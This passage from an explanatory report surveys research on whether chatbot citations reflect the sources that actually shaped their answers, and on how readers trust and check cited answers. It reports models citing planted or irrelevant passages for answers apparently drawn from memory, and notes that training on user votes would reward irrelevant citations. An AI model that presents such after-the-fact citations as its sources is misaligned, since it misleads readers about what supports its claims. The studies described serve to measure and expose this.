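*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, contains the best-known planting test. The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for RAG. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and included that passage among the documents given to the model. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the other two.

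Among the passages with planted words, the model cited 12 per cent of the unrelated ones, 57 per cent of those it had earlier judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent of those it had already cited for another statement. These figures exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the second answer no longer contained the original statement.

The 57 per cent is the share of planted passages that the model cited in one version of the test, although the abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. It is weak evidence about the model's ordinary citations. In the *Rocky* example, the two good citations remained, and the name may well have come from the passages they cite.

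In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) made the test stricter by allowing only one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between passages. Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model now cited the plot summary, though the passage about Ledger was still there.

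The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 per cent in a set based on other web pages. To check that the planted words were responsible, Khan and Bhuyan ran the test without them. Models then cited a passage from an unrelated question only 0.2 per cent of the time.

They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model. The training rewarded correct answers and, for one agent, good searching, but not good citations. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was three percentage points worse on the web pages.

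A model might cite the cartoon passage because it was told to answer from the passages and that one now contains the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked how often it applies. This explanation is hard to accept for the Ledger example, because another passage answered the question in full and the planted words were only a fragment. Either way, the test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it does not show that the answer came from memory.

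Telling a model who or what wrote a document can also change how it attributes its answers. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave models such labels, some of them false, and found a larger effect on Mistral and Llama 3 than on GPT-4.

### Changing the model's internal state

van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that make it cite. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers it computes on the way are its *activations*. The researchers asked the model for the capital of Uganda twice, once with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

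After the word "Kampala", the model can write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it favoured the bracket. They then copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*, and calculated how much of the difference between the runs each copied part restored:

(preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

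For instance, if the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −6 with the irrelevant one and −1 after copying, the score is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6), or 0.5, which means that part restores half of the difference.

One place where copying activations could restore or disrupt the citation was the word "Uganda" in the question, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that an early layer marks the name as one that also appears in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites the document. Many parts of the model contribute to this result. Disrupting a single part in the middle layers removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but restoring any single part typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent.

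To confirm that these parts affect citing, the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Strengthening them by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, and weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent, a large relative gain but still a very poor result.

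The activations where the model writes the answer were not among those that most affected citing. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may happen in parallel with answering rather than result from it. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that the answers came from memory. They also ran the patching on simple questions of one form, each with a single document, and chose cases where the model clearly cited one document and not the other.

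### Whether the results apply to commercial systems

Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller and older than the best models of late 2026. Command R+ is larger but dates from 2024. Outsiders also cannot use activation patching on companies' leading models, because it requires access to internal numbers that the companies do not share.

The alteration test only requires editing the documents and getting a second answer, so researchers could run it on any commercial model that accepts documents. It is harder to run on a chatbot that searches the web, because they can't edit other people's pages.

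The results of such tests are hard to predict. Larger Qwen models kept the original number more often, perhaps because they had memorized more facts, and leading commercial models have memorized many more. But the largest Qwen model was also the only one that often pointed out the conflict, and stronger models may do this more reliably. Abbas and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so their results don't show which tendency would be stronger in larger ones.

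### Why source use matters to a reader

For a reader who opens every source, it may not matter whether the claim or the citation came first. Scholars also sometimes remember a fact and then look for a reference, and this is generally accepted if the reference supports the fact.

Whether a chatbot uses its source matters more when the source changes. Suppose historians find that Corrie misdated her letter by a week, and the record office corrects its catalogue to put the collapse on 8 March. A chatbot that uses the catalogue will now give the new date, but one that answers from memory will still give 1 March and may cite the corrected entry. Before the correction, both would have passed any check of whether the source supported the answer. The alteration test in effect simulates such a correction. With small changes of date, the two Qwen models kept the old answer 4.6 and 8.5 per cent of the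 time.

The same problem arises when a source contradicts what most people believe, which is often why historians want the source. Setsuko S.'s diary ends in patriotic resolve, but Gemini invented a story for her that ends in disillusionment. A chatbot that had the diary but relied on the more familiar story could cite the diary and still get its ending wrong.

However, a model that always follows its documents will repeat their mistakes, such as dating the iPhone to 1967. Qwen2.5-14B often reported what the source said and added that it seemed wrong, which gives the reader both pieces of information.

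Wallat and colleagues propose that when an answer comes from memory, the model should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This would require a reliable way to identify such answers. Abbas and colleagues found the best signals by comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents. Even among the claims that their detector ranked as most suspicious, at most 45 per cent came from memory, so a label based on it would be wrong more than half the time.

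## How readers treat cited answers

Researchers opened the cited sources in nearly every study described so far, but ordinary readers may not. *Verified Misguidance* assumes that users "rarely verify the cited pages themselves", and most of the evidence suggests the same. Much of that evidence relies on people's reports of their own habits, though, and their answers vary greatly with how the question is worded and who is asked.

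### What people say they do

In August and September 2026, YouGov surveyed people in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). About 2,000 people took part in each country, according to fg-zettelkasten's unofficial summary of the report (2026). Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38 per cent of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 11 per cent in 2024. Among those who had used it for factual questions, 75 per cent trusted the answers.

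The 75 per cent figure excludes people who distrust chatbots too much to use them, and on simple questions the trust is often deserved. People's reasons for using AI are more worrying. While 64 per cent said they used it partly because it gave a faster and easier answer, only 21 per cent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. People who use a chatbot to save time have an obvious reason not to open its sources.

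*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (June 2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, draws on a different survey. It reports that across 27 countries and territories, 4 per cent of people always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media.

The 4 per cent who often click through are a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9 per cent of those surveyed used chatbots for news. This suggests that about 44 per cent of chatbot news users often click through, though the share could be anywhere from 37 to 53 per cent because both figures are rounded. These users are also unusually interested in news. The institute warns that people may misremember how often they click, or give the answer that sounds more responsible.

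The widely repeated figure of one in four comes from a third survey, in which Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. Reeves (2026) presents the results in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, an article in the trade magazine Press Gazette. Of the ChatGPT users, 26 per cent said they would click at least one media link in a response. The article's subheading shortens this to "click through to links", leaving out "would" and "media". The share was 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 per cent for Google's AI Mode, a more conversational kind of search.

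| Survey | Who the percentage covers | What they said | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI and News Report*, nine countries, August to September 2026 | People who had used AI for factual questions | They trusted the answers | 75 |
| *Digital News Report*, 27 countries and territories, published June 2026 | Everyone in the survey | They always or often click through from chatbots to news sources | 4 |
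| Ipsos for the AOP, UK, published July 2026 | ChatGPT users | They would click at least one media link in a response | 26 |

The AOP's members earn money from visits to their websites, and Reeves uses the low figure to argue that AI companies are harming them. This explains why the survey counted only links to media, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. A user who opened a government page but not a newspaper's would have counted as someone who did not click.

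Readers who click through to a source are also not always checking the answer. In the *Digital News Report*, 51 per cent of chatbot users who click through said they did so because they wanted more detail. Encouragingly, they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. However, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot to assess a source's reliability. This is risky, as the chatbots' conflicting answers about the invented case *Johnson v Smith & Co* showed.

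### What people do when researchers record it

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded people's behaviour instead of asking about it. (This is not the Ding whose team compared automatic graders.) In March 2024, the researchers, mostly at the University of Notre Dame, paid 303 people to ask ten questions each on a website that answered using GPT-4. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were numbers in brackets that showed a web address when someone moved the mouse over them.

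People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 10 per cent. This is a generous measure of checking, since it includes glances at an address and perhaps some accidental mouse movements, and it does not show whether anyone read the page.

Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42 per cent) looked at one or more addresses during the session. The share of answers they checked was much lower, so a survey that asks people whether they ever check will get a much higher figure than a count of checked answers. People with five citations were more likely to look at least once (58 per cent) than those with one (25 per cent), but they also had more citation numbers to move the mouse over.

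The participants chose their own questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so 10 per cent may be too low for a doctor or a historian at work. Website traffic is also a record of what readers do. Reeves reports that visits to leading British publishers through links from other sites fell by an average of 7.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. This is consistent with people stopping at the AI's answer, but traffic figures can't separate readers who wanted to check a claim from those who wanted the news.

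### Whether a citation raises trust

Participants in the Notre Dame experiment rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The 0.37-point rise from none to one is a small effect by the usual conventions, about a sixth of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings varied. The difference between one citation and five could easily be due to chance.

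For 87 of the participants, the website replaced the real citation addresses with ones from other people's questions. The best-known finding, according to the abstract, is that trust rose "even when the citations were random". Others have repeated this claim, including Aydin and colleagues in their paper on the Lighthouse chatbot, but the detailed results are less clear. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with this many people.

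The 0.27-point penalty is hard to explain. Random and valid citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, and people did so for only a tenth of the answers. For those few answers to pull the average down by 0.27, people would have had to rate them nearly three points lower. Answers whose random citations people checked had an average rating of 7.55, less than one point below the other answers. People also didn't trust later answers less after checking a random citation. The penalty may instead reflect differences between the people in the two groups. The statistical tests would tend to miss this, because they treat ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

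*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment that gives better evidence. Li and Aral showed real answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 adults representative of the American population. The nine questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Li and Aral registered their plan in advance and kept the text of each answer the same, varying only the presentation. Participants rated the answers on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness.

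Adding links significantly increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them. Whether the links were valid, broken or made up made no detectable difference. The increase was larger among people without a degree and people who had not worked in technology. Links significantly raised trust on three of the nine questions, about inflation, oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not on gun control, immigration, tax, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Perhaps people already had firmer views on some of those subjects.

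People would trust working and broken links equally if most never clicked them, because a broken link looks like any other until someone clicks it. Equal trust therefore doesn't show that people can't tell a good source from a bad one. Either way, a chatbot can gain trust by adding links, whether or not they work.

The two experiments' results seem to conflict on who checks sources. In the Notre Dame study, people who looked at an address trusted the answer less, probably because doubt made them look. Li and Aral found that people who trusted an AI answer more also clicked more, but spent less time on the answer. Some of those clicks may have come from interest rather than suspicion, which is another reason not to treat clicks as a measure of checking.

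### More citations and familiar names

*Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes by users who saw answers from two chatbots with web search and chose the better one. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported their claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim were not significantly associated with winning or losing.

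These are correlations, and an answer with more citations may also be longer or better researched. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were to pages on a related subject, which a user might still find useful. But training a chatbot on such votes would reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a good one.

Readers also judge a citation by the name on it. In the AOP's survey, trust in an AI answer was above 90 per cent when people completely trusted the outlet it cited, about 25 per cent when they were neutral about the outlet, and about 10 per cent when they completely distrusted it (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*). The AOP has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable, and people who trust newspapers may also be more trusting in general. Still, judging a source by its reputation is quick and sensible.

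Readers who rely on a source's reputable name will miss cases where the source does not support the claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, for example, GPT-5 favoured official pages but often cited pages that did not support its claims.

### Warnings that lower trust in everything

Li and Aral tested a way to warn readers about a chatbot's weaker statements by highlighting text in orange where the model's confidence was low. Some participants saw only the orange highlights, and others also saw green ones where confidence was high.

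Both highlighted versions reduced trust and willingness to share, and the all-orange version reduced them more. According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low". However, nobody saw green highlighting alone, so the orange text may have caused the whole drop, and the experiment can't show that marking a statement as reliable makes people trust it less.

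A useful warning would lower trust in the wrong statements but not in the right ones. The experiment measured trust in the answer as a whole and did not test whether anyone found an error, so it can't show whether the warnings did this. But participants who saw the highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answer than those who saw plain text, so they seem to have discounted the answer rather than investigated it.

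General explanations had even less effect. Some participants read Google's description of how AI Overviews work, including their strengths and weaknesses, and on average it changed neither their trust nor their willingness to share. It increased both among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it also says that "high quality web results" reduce errors. Knowing more about AI may still make readers more cautious. In the nine-country survey, people who better understood AI's limitations trusted it slightly less, according to fg-zettelkasten, but a survey can't show that the knowledge caused the lower trust.

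### Why checking takes so long

Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes to check one answer, while some of the European broadcasters' journalists took several hours. Most of the difference comes from the sources and how thorough the checker has to be.

Readers can confirm in seconds that a cited page exists, but to confirm that it supports a claim they have to find the right passage, and a link usually opens at the top of the page. The passage could be one sentence in a court decision or in the 1,688 pages of Corio's history of Milan. Bad citations take the longest to check, because readers have to go through the whole document to be sure that it doesn't support the claim.

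Some cited sources are hard for readers to check. A paywall may show only the headline and first paragraph, which is enough to confirm the subject but not the claim. A reader who doesn't know Hindi can't check what a BBC Hindi article reports about merchant sailors without asking another machine to translate it. Setsuko S.'s diary is harder still, because a reader would have to find a privately printed book and read it in Japanese. Checking papers that nobody has digitised may require a journey or a long correspondence with an archivist. Some people do start this process, and ask archives for records that do not exist.

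Readers who have just a minute will check only that the cited source exists. This catches a fabricated reference but not a distortion, an omission or a real page that lacks the claim.

### Citations that are quicker to check

A more specific citation saves the reader much of the work of checking an answer. For example, a chatbot might write that the Penmouth harbour wall fell because the builder used bad stone, and that Anne Corrie's letter is in a box of 300.

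| What the chatbot provides | What the reader has to do | What the reader could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the record office | Find the collection, the box and the letter | Everything, if the reader gives up |
| The reference code of the box | Order the box and look through 300 letters | Much the same |
| The letter's writer and date | Find one letter and read it | Other documents that disagree |
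| The quotation "the builder used bad stone" | Read five words | That this was Mr Pell's opinion |
| A scan of the letter with the sentence marked | Read a few lines of handwriting | Other documents that disagree |

The short quotation is the quickest to check and the most misleading. Corrie wrote those five words, but the quotation leaves out Mr Pell and the surveyor. A quotation needs enough surrounding text to show who is speaking and with what reservations.

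A scan also lets readers spot transcription errors such as "Liuva 11". For printed books, a volume and page number, as in HistoRAG, is a good compromise. With Lighthouse's prepared answers, the archive does the checking instead of the reader.

These designs clearly reduce the time a check takes. Neither the Notre Dame experiment nor Li and Aral's tested whether they also lead people to check more often or catch more errors. A quotation might even make things worse if readers treat it as they treat links, as a sign of care, and don't check it. To find out, researchers could plant known errors in cited answers, give some readers links and others marked passages, and count the errors each group found.

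### When it is reasonable not to check

Readers, including scholars, also skip footnotes in books and articles. Hundreds of papers cited the made-up article that Retraction Watch described in 2017, though nobody could have read it. It would be odd to expect someone who asks a chatbot about the weather in 1887 to check sources more carefully than scholars do.

A chatbot writes most of its answers for one person, so if that person doesn't check the citation, probably nobody will. A published footnote, by contrast, has many potential readers, and one who finds a mistake can write to the publisher. An author who invents sources also risks their career.

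How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a check takes three minutes and 30 per cent of citations are bad, which is close to the average in *Verified Misguidance*, a reader will spend about ten minutes for every bad citation found (3 / 0.30). As a rough guide, checking is then worthwhile if relying on a bad citation would be worse for the reader than losing ten minutes. That is unlikely for a question about a film and almost certain for a date in a legal filing. An unsupported claim may also be true, in which case a reader who did not check it loses nothing.

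As citations improve, checking them becomes less worthwhile. If only 2 per cent were bad, finding each bad one would take two and a half hours, and most people would sensibly stop looking. The remaining errors would then be more likely to go unnoticed.

Aydin and colleagues point out that professional standards require historians to examine the original documents, whatever a chatbot tells them. They suspect that the general public may prefer the convenience of a single answer, and may trust a system more than a human historian because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on machines. They hope to test this once Lighthouse is in wider use. In Li and Aral's study, however, participants on average trusted the same text less when they believed that AI had produced it.
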